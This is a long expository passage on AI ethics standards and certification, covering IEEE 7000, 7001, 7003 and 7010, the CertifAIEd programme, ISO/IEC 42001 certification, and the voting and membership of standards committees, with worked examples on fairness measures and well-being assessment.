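| Value and quality | Ethical value requirement | Threat | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equality:** inclusion | Uninsured patients get appointments with specialists as readily as insured patients | Doctors take less care with uninsured patients, or specialists turn them away | Hide insurance status from the company's doctors; agree affordable fees with specialists | Over three months, the shares of insured and uninsured patients seen within 14 days of referral differ by at most 5 percentage points |
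| **Privacy:** informed consent | Patients understand who will receive their data before they agree | Patients click through a long legal notice | One-page notice, with "decline" as easy to select as "accept" | At least 45 of 50 laypeople who read the notice can name the recipients |
| **Accuracy:** quality of diagnosis | Doctors do not diagnose by video what they need to examine in person | A doctor in a hurry makes a guess | The doctor must confirm that video was sufficient before closing the case | Independent doctors review 200 recorded consultations and disagree with that judgment in no more than 4 |
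| **Honesty:** sincere recommendations | Doctors recommend specialists on merit | Doctors recommend friends, or one another as a favour | Doctors declare financial ties; software flags mutual recommendations | The software flags at least 19 of 20 mutual recommendations planted by a tester |

Accuracy conflicts with privacy here. Independent doctors can review consultations only if the company records them, and patients may not want a video of themselves describing their symptoms to exist. The start-up's chosen mission put accuracy near the top of the ranking, so the team could decide to record consultations only with separate consent and delete each video after 30 days. These decisions add two privacy requirements. A tester would check that refusing to be recorded does not affect a patient's access to care, and would search the company's storage for videos older than 30 days.

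Consent also affects the accuracy test. If patients with embarrassing or complicated conditions refuse recording more often than others, the 200 reviewed consultations will be easier cases than average, and the company could pass the test without finding its worst mistakes. The team would have to decide whether to accept that weakness, and the register would show who accepted it.

### What the standard leaves open

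A company that put privacy first could record nothing and check its diagnoses in a less reliable way. Both companies could conform to IEEE 7000. The standard does not determine which values must take priority, beyond the seven criteria and legal limits. It also doesn't set an acceptable level of harm. The company decides with its stakeholders whether doctors may misjudge 1, 4 or 20 consultations in 200.

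This is deliberate, because the same standard has to work for a telemedicine service and a voice assistant, in countries with different traditions, and one set of thresholds would suit very few of them. But the lack of set thresholds also makes the standard a weak constraint. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, criticises the IEEE 7000 series and other governance instruments for often lacking enforceable controls throughout an AI system's life. Catapang proposes numerical thresholds that would automatically stop a model from moving to the next stage of development. A company could put such thresholds in its Value Register, though someone would still have to choose the numbers.

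A firm could therefore follow every step and still build a harmful product. It could consult sympathetic stakeholders, rank the values to suit its business plan, set thresholds low enough to pass, and document all of it properly. It could also act in good faith and fail to foresee the harm.

Spiekermann and Winkler answer part of this objection by questioning whether anyone can measure how ethical a product is. They doubt that ratings after launch can show this, because one user may appreciate the privacy a system offers while another doesn't notice it, and they recommend collecting users' experiences instead. Outsiders can, however, verify the engineers' effort. Spiekermann and Winkler propose measuring a company's "ethical maturity" by how many core value clusters its design addresses, and they treat the Value Register as objective proof of good intentions. They also expect companies to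 watch for unforeseen harms after launch, add them to the register and change the design.

This partly answers the charge of bad faith. A firm that sets a weak threshold has to record it under someone's name, which gives an auditor something to challenge. But a register records only what people did and wrote, which is weak evidence of what they intended. Counting clusters also rewards a company for addressing many values rather than for addressing the most important one well. Above all, good intentions don't help a patient whose doctor missed a serious illness on video. The tests in the register are better evidence about the product than the effort behind them, and Spiekermann and Winkler's recommendation to set thresholds is a stronger answer than their appeal to intent.

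The telemedicine case supports both the method and its critics. The analysis found that rating doctors could breed distrust in the profession. The chief executive heard this a year into the project but did not want to accept it. He spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, which declined to cooperate, and then abandoned the ratings. The process had identified the problem that stopped the plan, even though students had stood in for doctors, but it could not make him act on the warning. The case is encouraging but limited evidence, because the method's developers ran the study and reported the outcome. They concluded that companies should start the process before settling on a business model.

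### Adoption by ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 through the fast-track procedure open to IEEE texts. Their joint subcommittee on software and systems engineering, not the one on AI, was responsible. Voting on the final draft ran from 20 May to 7 October 2022, and the joint standard appeared that November. It reprints IEEE's 2021 text with a new cover and foreword, so a company that already followed IEEE 7000 did not need to change anything.

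With its adoption by ISO/IEC, the document now counts as an international standard under EU law. National standards bodies can also issue it as their own, as Denmark's Dansk Standard did on 25 November 2022 with *Systems and software engineering* (2022). The new number places the standard in an established series on managing a system's life cycle, where systems engineers are more likely to find it than in a collection on ethics. In *AI Watch*, a study for the European Commission, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) expected ISO/IEC adoption to make the standard easier to use in Europe, but they found that it gave little coverage to the stages after design.

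Adoption did not make the standard compulsory. Estonia's national catalogue lists "None" for directives or regulations connected with ISO/IEC/IEEE's 2022 standard.

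## IEEE standards for transparency, bias, well-being and other single concerns

IEEE 7000 leaves the choice of values to the company, but most of the other standards in the series start from a concern that IEEE has already chosen. IEEE 7001 is about transparency, IEEE 7003 about bias in algorithms, and IEEE 7010 about human well-being.

IEEE 7001 has the most direct link to EAD. IEEE set up the standard's working group in response to a recommendation under EAD's general principles. The project was authorised on 7 December 2016 (IEEE, 2022), six days before the first draft of EAD appeared. Some members of the IEEE 7010 working group had also helped to write EAD's chapter on well-being. Bias has its own standard too, although it is not one of EAD's eight principles.

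### IEEE 7001: transparent to whom?

EAD recommends testable levels of transparency and says that different people need different kinds. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped draft the standard, describe in *IEEE P7001* how the working group put these ideas into it. Their account covers the draft as it stood a few months before IEEE approved it. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a decision or action, in a form the recipient can understand. It sets a separate scale for each of five stakeholder groups, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed system already offers, and some of the higher levels depend on techniques that were still being researched.

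The table gives abbreviated requirements for robots, with the scores Winfield and colleagues gave to RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear.

| Group | Level 1 | Higher levels | RoboTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | 2: interactive guide or simulation; 3: the robot explains its last action; 4: it answers "what would you do if…?" | 1 and 2 |
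| **Public and bystanders** | The robot identifies itself as a machine | 2: people can find out what data it collects | 1 |
| **Safety certifiers** | Documents show how the maker tested the system | 3: a simulation of the system; the upper levels may require source code and the means to repeat the tests | 2 |
| **Accident investigators** | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident | 2: time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements; 3: standard format, plus high-level decisions; 4: reasons for those decisions; 5: tools to visualise the log | 2 |
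| **Lawyers and expert witnesses** | The maker has certified quality management | 2: ethical risk assessment; 3: processes for ethical governance; 4: full audit trails | 2 |

RoboTED is a robot bear that talks through an online chatbot, recognises faces with cameras in its eyes, and can crawl. Its manual warns parents that a child might become addicted to the bear or come to believe that it cares about them. The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes up, which is enough to reach level 1 for the public. To reach level 2, its maker would also have to tell a visiting child's parents, for example, what the cameras record.

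The original design kept no log of events, so it would presumably have scored 0 for transparency to accident investigators. Winfield and colleagues assumed that the designers added a log after an ethical risk assessment. Suppose the bear crawls towards the stairs, and a child follows it and falls. The level 2 log would show what the cameras saw and when the motors moved. Investigators would need level 3 to learn that the bear had decided to explore, and level 4 to learn why. Similarly, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, event recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

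The bear's score on the lawyers' scale looks generous. Most of the scales are cumulative, so a system at level 2 must also meet level 1. The users' scale is an exception, because a designer can offer an interactive guide instead of a manual. If the lawyers' scale is cumulative, the maker needs certified quality management as well as a risk assessment, but the published scoring mentions only the assessment.

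Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group, so a robot with a good manual and no other transparency features would qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system "is compliant", and they want makers to report a level for each group, with evidence. The draft leaves makers to decide which levels a particular product needs, preferably after an ethical risk assessment, because a vacuum cleaner can do less harm than a car.

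In 2021 the drafters thought that a robot able to explain its last action was beyond the state of the art. A toy built on a current language model could easily produce an explanation, though not necessarily a true one. An assessor who checked only that the function existed would award the toy level 3, but one who also applied the draft's definition of transparency would want evidence that the explanation was honest and gave the actual causes, and the maker might have none. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model, so a false explanation could do more harm than no explanation.

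The standard is deliberately general, and its drafters hoped others would write more precise versions for fields such as healthcare and driverless cars. IEEE lists no active projects for the working group. Some researchers have worked out the details themselves. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, an experiment on how people respond to robots, used IEEE 7001 to design the robot's transparency features, which included explanatory gestures and signs in the room.

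### IEEE 7003: documenting bias

IEEE (2025) published its standard on algorithmic bias in January 2025. The standard helps users "address" bias, but its original aim was more ambitious. In the 2017 project description, which *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) reproduces, the aim was to help users certify how they had worked to "address and eliminate" negative bias.

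Eliminating all bias would make many systems useless. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is supposed to favour people who can do the job. The IEEE working group calls this intended preference "productive bias" and distinguishes it from harmful bias, which contributes to social inequality. A company has to explain which biases are productive and which are harmful in a "bias profile", the central document of the standard.

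In the January 2022 draft that Soler Garrido and colleagues reviewed, this documentation covers the company's findings about datasets, algorithms, stakeholders, intended uses and the settings in which people will use the system. It also covers how the company tried to reduce bias, what bias remains, and why the company considers it acceptable.

For the hiring software, the company would first identify the people whom bias could affect, such as applicants, and those who could introduce it, perhaps including the managers whose past decisions supplied the training data. It would then look in the data for protected characteristics, such as sex, and for proxies that reveal them. A career gap, for instance, may indicate that an applicant is a woman who has had children. The company would test the software for each setting in which it expects customers to use it, and tell them those limits, because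 software that works for graduate jobs in one country may work badly for warehouse jobs in another. After launch, it would check whether performance had drifted.

The company also has to choose a measure of fairness, justify it in light of the software's purpose, and decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable. The draft provides questions to guide this choice but does not require a particular measure. An example shows why. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The software shortlists 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 20 per cent of unqualified ones, whatever their sex.

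| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified applicants shortlisted | 10 of 50 | 14 of 70 |
| All applicants shortlisted | 50 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 80% | 63% |

The software is fair if fairness means equal error rates. But women's selection rate is 0.76 times men's, so the software fails the four-fifths rule. The shortlist is also less reliable for women, since 37 per cent of the women on it are unqualified, compared with 20 per cent of the men.

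The same conflict arises with other numbers. If *p* is the proportion of a group that is qualified, *t* the proportion of qualified applicants shortlisted and *f* the proportion of unqualified applicants shortlisted, then the qualified share of the shortlist is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, that share must differ too, unless the software never shortlists an unqualified applicant. Even software that made no mistakes would shortlist 50 men and 30 women, a ratio of 0.6, which is further from meeting the four-fifths rule than before.

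Which measure is best depends partly on how much the company trusts its definition of "qualified". If the definition comes from managers who underrated women, the figure of 30 is a result of bias, and equal error rates would preserve that bias. An engineer can't settle this from the software's output, so it makes sense to require the company to give reasons for its choice. But a company can pick the measure on which its product does best and write the justification afterwards. Soler Garrido and colleagues wanted more objective criteria for choosing measures and thresholds. IEEE has a separate project on evaluating the fairness of machine learning, P3198, which *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists as a draft.

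A frank bias profile could also help someone who sues the company. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) offers to help clients create a bias profile and also offers "privileged" bias testing. Legal privilege can keep some communications between lawyers and clients out of court. That protection may encourage companies to test more thoroughly, but it also gives them a reason to leave the worst results out of the profile.

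### IEEE 7010: measuring well-being

IEEE 7010, published in 2020, is the most direct attempt to put EAD's well-being principle into practice. In their paper *IEEE 7010*, Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who belonged to the standard's working group, describe a well-being impact assessment with five activities.

Suppose a company sells software that sets shifts for supermarket staff. In the first activity, the company analyses what the software does and whom it could affect, and interviews managers, staff and perhaps their families. In the second, it selects indicators of well-being, such as satisfaction with life or hours of sleep, and records the source of each and the reason for choosing it. In the third, it collects data before the software is introduced and at intervals afterwards, both from people the software affects and from similar people it doesn't. In the fourth, it analyses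 the data and improves the software, and in the fifth, it repeats the process.

The indicators cover twelve domains: affect (people's feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, health, human settlements, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. Many come from established surveys. Indicators this broad can reveal harms that a check for bias would miss. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) gives the example of a developer who discovers that a system could increase air pollution.

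It is much harder to show that a product caused a change in well-being. Suppose supermarket staff rate their satisfaction with life on a scale from 0 to 10, and their average falls from 6.8 to 6.5 in the year after the software arrives. Among similar staff in other shops, it falls from 6.9 to 6.8. The comparison group suggests satisfaction would have dropped by 0.1 anyway, so the estimated effect of the software is −0.2.

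The estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. They might not have if, for example, the shops that bought the software were also cutting staff. The effect is also small compared with the ordinary variation in people's scores. If changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of two points, the company would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need more in practice, because colleagues in the same shop have the same managers and the same bad weeks. A start-up with 200 users could not run a study this large, but a supermarket chain could, and it could get a more convincing answer by introducing the software in randomly chosen shops first.

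National statistics can hide a product's effect on its users. If software reduced the life satisfaction of 10,000 people by a full point in a country of 10 million, the national average would fall by only 0.001 points. Schiff and colleagues point out that many existing indicators are national, and they allow companies to adapt them. Soler Garrido and colleagues still found the indicators better suited to assessing the effects of AI across a population than the risks of a single product.

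Schiff and colleagues accept that attribution is difficult but argue that companies should refine their assessments rather than abandon them. This is reasonable for the interviews, which may reveal problems that a company can fix without statistical confirmation, such as shifts that change at a day's notice and leave staff unable to arrange childcare. The case for the surveys is weaker, particularly for small companies. The assessment can also require sensitive information about people's health and feelings, so a company could intrude on its users' privacy by measuring their well-being. When the standard appeared, there were no case studies of its use.

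### What an assessor can check

A requirement is checkable if two competent assessors working separately would usually reach the same conclusion, and if some products would fail it. A statement that only urges good practice may be good advice, but almost anyone can claim to have followed it.

An assessor can check the time-stamped log in IEEE 7001 by moving the robot's arm and looking for the entry. It is also easy to check that a user manual exists, but harder to judge whether it adequately explains how the robot behaves "in different circumstances", because one assessor might expect a section on stairs while another might not. Soler Garrido and colleagues made the same complaint about words such as "appropriate" and "detailed" in the draft.

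With IEEE 7003, an assessor can confirm that a company chose a measure of fairness, gave its reasons and met its own threshold, but two assessors could easily disagree about whether the reasons were good. With IEEE 7010, an assessor can confirm that the company interviewed stakeholders and collected data before launch. The standard doesn't specify everything the company should do if well-being falls, because the right response depends on the product.

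IEEE 7010 is a "recommended practice", which is weaker than a full IEEE standard and stronger than a guide. Its users "should" follow the procedures, while users of a full standard must. This difference matters less than one might expect, because whether compliance can be checked also depends on how specific the wording is. A mandatory clause requiring a company to provide "appropriate information" would be nearly impossible to fail, while an optional recommendation to survey at least 500 users before launch would be easy to check.

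Requiring the same number of both a hospital robot and a music app would also be strange, though versions for particular industries could be stricter. Precision also has a drawback. The easiest IEEE 7001 requirement to verify is that a robot recorded its movements, but a family whose child was hurt would mostly want to know why the robot moved as it did. A log of reasons is more useful but much harder to check, because the assessor has to confirm that the reasons are true.

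### The rest of the series

Other standards in the series deal with narrower subjects. IEEE 7002, for example, has checklists and diagrams that companies can use to assess their privacy practices. IEEE 7007 contains ontologies for use in designing ethical robots. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them.

| Number | Subject | Status and year |
|---|---|---|
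| 7002 | Process for protecting personal data | Published 2022 |
| 7004 | Data about children and students | In development as of 2020 |
| 7005 | Employers' use of workers' data | Published 2021 |
| 7006 | Software agents that manage personal data | In development as of 2020 |
| 7007 | Ontologies for ethical robots | Published 2021 |
| 7008 | Nudging by robots and AI | In development as of 2020 |
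| 7009 | Fail-safe design | Published 2024 |
| 7010.1 | Environmental and social responsibility of companies | In development as of July 2026 |
| 7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | In development as of July 2026 |
| 7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | Published 2025 |
| 7013 | Automated facial analysis | In development as of 2020 |
| 7014 | Emulated empathy | Published 2024 |
| 7014.1 | Emulated empathy in general-purpose AI "partners" | Published 2026 |
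| 7016 | Metaverse systems | In development as of July 2026 |
| 7022 | Generative and agentic AI in businesses | In development as of July 2026 |
| 7030 | Extended reality | In development as of July 2026 |

The July 2026 entries come from the IEEE committee on the social implications of technology. P7011 was one of the original projects and now has an acting chair. The project may be difficult partly because people who disagree about politics also tend to disagree about which newspapers to trust.

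Some projects disappear without producing a standard. An older list on IEEE's *Society for Social Implications of Technology Standards Committee* page included P2987, a project on technology that helps one person control another, such as a smart lock used by an abusive partner. The 2026 list doesn't include P2987 as either a project or a published standard. IEEE may have dropped it or moved it to another committee.

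Two of the newer documents deal with kinds of AI that have spread since EAD. IEEE 7014.1 covers general-purpose AI that acts as a partner to its user and imitates empathy, as companion chatbots do. P7022 is meant to set requirements and evaluation criteria for generative AI and for agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The projects on extended reality and the metaverse cover a subject that EAD's First Edition left out. No title on the committee's list mentions the other two subjects it omitted, autonomous weapons and artificial general intelligence.

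## Certification against ethical criteria

CertifAIEd is IEEE's programme for certifying AI systems on ethical grounds. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) has been developing it with outside contributors since 2018. The programme has its own criteria, so a company can earn the mark without claiming conformity with IEEE 7000 or any other standard in the series. IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) describes four sets:

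- **Transparency** concerns the values built into a system and openness about the choices its makers and operators made.
- **Accountability** treats people and organisations as responsible for what a system does, even if it learns or acts on its own.
- **Algorithmic bias** concerns systematic errors and repeated behaviour that lead to unfair outcomes.
- **Privacy** concerns respect for the private life and public identity of people, groups and communities.

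Transparency and accountability are also EAD principles, and the privacy criteria overlap with EAD's principle of data agency. The EAD principles of well-being and effectiveness have no dedicated set of criteria.

### From enquiry to certificate

IEEE first tried the process at Wiener Stadtwerke, a company owned by the City of Vienna that provides energy, public transport and cemetery services. The fullest account, IEEE SA's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*, was written by Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the company, so it gives the applicant's view.

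The system under assessment sorted customer emails for the group's energy supplier. The company received more than 1,000 a day, and someone had to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories. Even at less than 30 seconds per email, this took up one employee's whole day. The company trained a classifier on several hundred thousand emails that staff had already sorted. Staff still read every email and decided how to answer it.

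IEEE SA's *AI Ethics Certification*, a leaflet for companies, describes four stages in the current process. At the enquiry stage, an assessor and the applicant agree on what the assessment will cover. In Vienna, the company explained its classifier, training data and working procedures to a panel of five IEEE experts.

The second stage, ethical profiling, determines which criteria apply. The Vienna panel rated how likely the classifier was to undermine each of 26 values, including dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination. It judged the overall risk low and chose the set of accountability criteria, only some of which the company had to address. IEEE led this stage, according to Neppel, Schabus and colleagues (2022) in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*. Under the current process, the assessor and the company must agree on the values at stake, which gives the company some influence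 over how demanding its assessment will be.

At the assessment stage, the company collects evidence for each criterion. Wiener Stadtwerke had to address 43 criteria. Some were technical, such as error analysis, and others organisational, such as human authority and the avoidance of "inaction, delay and indifference". The company submitted a 150-page document, called a Case for Ethics, containing screenshots, meeting minutes, organisation charts and details of the software. Schabus described this on a slide as "einiges an Arbeit", or quite a bit of work.

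Finally, a certifier reviews the file, writes a report and, if satisfied, issues the certificate. In Vienna, the panel that had rated the risks also judged the evidence. Under the current process, a separate IEEE-authorised certifier does the final review.

### Certified products

IEEE announced on 15 November 2021 that Vienna had become the first city to earn the mark. The certificate covered only one email classifier at a city-owned company.

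The next well-documented case is Digicust, an Austrian logistics start-up. The German testing company TÜV SÜD (2024) announced that it had issued its first CertifAIEd certificate to the firm. The process took about a year and ended in summer 2024, according to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust*.

In September 2025 LG Electronics earned the mark for ThinQ ON, a home hub that uses generative AI to control household devices. IEEE SA's *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities* calls it the first AI product to receive CertifAIEd certification. Digicust had obtained a certificate for its AI application a year earlier, so the claim is true only if "product" is read narrowly, perhaps as a physical device.

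IEEE gives no total for certified products on its programme pages, although IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification* has a heading for a registry. Three documented cases in about four years suggest slow uptake, but companies may hold unpublicised certificates.

The news media have a separate scheme, run by the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), an American non-profit that audits publishers. AAM assesses publishers' AI policies and practices against its own "Eight Pillars". AAM's *Editor & Publisher Becomes First Publisher to Achieve AAM Ethical AI Certification* announced the first certificate for a publisher on 9 September 2026. On 29 October 2026 the British media auditor ABC announced a partnership with AAM on ethical AI certification in *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media*.

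### Certified people

IEEE also certifies individuals through IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Professional Certification*, which requires at least a year's experience of using AI at work, a course and an exam. The certificate lasts three years. For those who study alone, the course and exam cost $1,198 for IEEE members and $1,448 for non-members. The certificate is evidence that its holder understands IEEE's method, but not evidence about the products the holder works on, which need separate certification.

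Certified professionals need further training to carry out assessments, and can now take a practical master class to become lead assessors. IEEE SA's older, undated leaflet *Authorized CertifAIEd™ Assessor* describes a two-week course, including private study, followed by an exam. Two weeks is short preparation for judging everything from a model's error analysis to a company's chain of command, unless the trainee already knows much of it.

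The figures for people are better than those for products. IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0* (November 2024) reported 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries. An undated list in IEEE SA's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™* has about 300 names, and the register of certified professionals has about 240, including at least two duplicates. The known product certificates would provide work for very few of these people, though many probably use the training in their ordinary jobs.

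IEEE has since created a cheaper option that gives assessors a larger role. IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* describes a programme in which a lead assessor pays $999 a year for a licence to carry out basic reviews. A company whose product has been reviewed pays $499 a year for a place on a register, and can later upgrade to full certification for $2,999, less the listing fee. IEEE states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for certification, but customers could easily miss the difference because the logo reads "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd", and the last word sounds like "certified".

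### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard requires an organisation to assess risks, keep records, assign responsibility for AI, monitor performance and respond to problems. CEPA, a think tank, reports that AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM have certificates, though those of AWS, Google and Microsoft cover only parts of their AI operations. It adds that certification does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent people from misusing Claude.

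LG Electronics holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management of AI and an IEEE certificate for a single device, ThinQ ON. KED Global's *LG gets global AI management system certification* (2024) reported the ISO/IEC certificate on 22 January 2024, more than a year and a half before ThinQ ON earned the IEEE mark.

| | CertifAIEd for products | CertifAIEd for professionals | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
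| **What the certificate covers** | One product, service or system | One person's knowledge | An organisation's management of AI, or part of it |
| **Main evidence** | The company's Case for Ethics | Work experience and an exam | Policies, records and an audit of how staff apply them |
| **Who checks it** | An assessor, then a certifier | IEEE | A certification company |
| **Who approves the checker** | IEEE | IEEE runs the scheme itself | An accreditation body, if the certifier has sought accreditation |

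ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems, appeared in 2025, after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard they certify against. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026. LG received its certificate before either of these events. Accreditation bodies could already judge certifiers against general rules for management-system audits, so an early certificate isn't necessarily a bad one, but a buyer would do well to ask who had accredited the certifier at the time.

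According to Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, the Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certifiers by September 2026. This number is a poor measure of uptake in the two countries, because one certifier can issue a single certificate or hundreds, and A Good Certification Group, one of the four, works in 17 countries.

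CEPA expects many companies to seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a commercial credential and separately follow EN 18286, the European quality-management standard written for the EU's AI Act. Large companies can afford both, but small ones may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

### What a certificate shows

A CertifAIEd certificate shows that reviewers accepted a company's evidence on the criteria they applied. On its European website, IEEE describes the programme as an assessment of "ethics governance" during design and implementation. This makes it closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than the phrase "product certification" suggests.

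The published results for ThinQ ON fit that description. LG AI Research's *2025 LG AI 윤리 책무성 보고서*, the group's annual report on AI ethics, cites an AI ethics office and a compulsory policy on responsible AI as evidence of accountability. For privacy, it cites a data-security system and a privacy impact assessment; for transparency, a user manual and defences against attacks designed to mislead the AI; and for bias, preventive measures, tuning for Korean and plans to adapt the device for other regions.

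These are sensible measures, and an assessor can confirm that they exist. But LG AI Research gives no error rates and describes the assessment as qualitative. It still concludes that the mark means LG has blocked the risk of wrong or biased conclusions in advance. The published evidence does not support this. Generative AI still makes mistakes, and a buyer cannot learn from a policy or a manual how often this device makes them.

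Product certification can still go further than an audit of management. For example, the Vienna criteria included error analysis and reducing false positives for one classifier.

A buyer also needs to know which criteria applied. Suppose that 900 of Vienna's 1,000 daily emails are in fluent German and 100 are not, and that the classifier sends 4 per cent of the first group and 12 per cent of the second to the wrong team. It would misdirect 48 emails a day, an overall error rate of 4.8 per cent. That rate looks low, but customers with less fluent German would have to wait for a transfer three times as often as fluent writers. The Vienna panel considered discrimination when it rated the risks, but because it chose only the accountability set, the company did not have to submit evidence on the bias criteria.

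Certificates can also go out of date. IEEE's description of the process ends when the company receives the mark and mentions no reassessment after an update. This matters much more for a home hub, whose maker could replace the underlying model overnight, than for a stable email classifier. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is less affected by such changes because it covers the company's procedures for managing them. Studies of older management-system standards offer some evidence on whether certified companies behave better.

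### When the assessed company pays

Companies pay for both kinds of certification. A certifier that rejects many applicants may lose business to a more lenient one. Customers and others who rely on the certificate usually have no say in who does the checking.

CertifAIEd's main safeguard is the division of work between assessor and certifier. The assessor explains the criteria and comments on the company's evidence before the company submits its final file. This helps small firms without ethics specialists, but it also makes the assessor partly a coach, who may want the client to succeed. The certifier then reviews the file independently. IEEE's leaflet for assessors also allows them to sell advice on meeting the criteria, provided it is "independent of" an assessment. The leaflet does not make clear whether an assessor may advise a company and later assess it.

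The ThinQ ON certification depended more on the final review because the assessor, LG AI Research, belongs to the same corporate group as LG Electronics. When it joined the programme in 2024, LG AI Research announced that it would give priority to products from LG affiliates and global partners. IEEE SA checked its assessment of ThinQ ON in three steps before granting the mark. If IEEE SA did this thoroughly, the corporate connection may have done no harm. But IEEE also had an interest in the outcome, because it earns fees from the programme and could advertise a well-known brand as a success. Digicust's certificate is more reassuring because it came from an outside testing company.

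For ISO/IEC 42001, the equivalent safeguard is accreditation. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers, bars them from consulting on management systems and requires someone other than the auditors to make the final certification decision. A certifier that breaks these rules can lose its accreditation. Certifiers still pay fees to the bodies that accredit them, but UKAS is Britain's only national accreditation body, which makes it harder for a British certifier to choose a lenient one.

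Even so, auditing and helping can be hard to tell apart. The chief executive of A Good Certification Group told Lagonsin's publication that its audits leave organisations "better than we found them". Clients may well want that, but an auditor who suggests an improvement one year may be reluctant to criticise it the next. AAM, by contrast, includes certification in publishers' membership, so no publisher pays separately for a favourable result, though AAM still depends on subscriptions from the publishers it certifies.

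Greater openness would help with all of these arrangements. A reader considering the framework commented under IEEE's article on Vienna, asking to see the full report, the 26 values and the 43 criteria. If companies published their Case for Ethics and the certifier's comments, with confidential details removed, outsiders could judge how strict an assessment was.

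## Who writes the standards and how long it takes

To start work on an IEEE standard, a committee sends the Standards Board of the IEEE Standards Association a project authorisation request, which sets out the proposed standard's subject, its purpose and who needs it. If the board agrees, the project has up to four years, which the board can extend.

A working group then writes the draft. In most of the 7000 series, members take part as individuals, so an engineer at a software company formally represents only herself. A separate balloting group votes on the finished draft. Its members state their interest category, such as producer, user, academic or government, and IEEE's rules do not allow one category to dominate.

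The ballot is valid only if at least 75 per cent of the group return their votes and fewer than 30 per cent of those who reply abstain. The draft passes if at least 75 per cent of the votes for or against are in favour. If 75 people in a group of 100 reply and 15 of them abstain, the draft needs 45 of the remaining 60 votes, which is less than half of the group.

Members who vote against the draft have to explain what change would win their approval. The working group must answer every comment but can reject the proposed changes. It sends the revised draft and any unresolved objections back to the balloting group, whose members can change their votes. A review committee then checks that the project followed the rules. The Standards Board gives final approval without reopening the technical debate or requiring that anyone has tried the standard on a real product.

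### National votes

At ISO and IEC, experts write the drafts but countries vote on them. Each country has one vote, so Luxembourg's counts as much as China's. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions are not counted. If 40 participating members vote, a draft with 29 votes in favour and 11 against fails.

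Each country's standards body decides how to vote by consulting a "mirror committee" of domestic experts. CEN and CENELEC work similarly, but they give larger countries more weight in formal votes. Before a formal vote, they hold a public enquiry in which outsiders can comment on the draft.

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. In 2025 its members voted on a proposal to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 directly as a European standard. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), 21 approved, none objected and five abstained.

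Companies have no vote in these systems, but a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office, while a small German company can influence only Germany's vote. In 50 interviews with experts on AI standards for the Oxford study *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi heard that some large technology companies place staff on several national committees and so influence several votes. One expert told a campaign group that people from seven countries made very similar points at a European meeting, and that "they all have the same line manager".

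### Who takes part and what it costs

Standards bodies publish little about who writes their texts. IEEE prints the names of working group members and voters at the front of a standard, but usually not their employers. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates business lobbying in Brussels, tried to compile its own list of JTC 21 participants, mainly by searching LinkedIn. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who said they were involved or whose colleagues said so. The report also analysed the few national committees that publish their membership.

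| Committee | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| **JTC 21** (143 people identified) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| **French committee** | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| **British committee** (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |

More than half of the corporate representatives on JTC 21 worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

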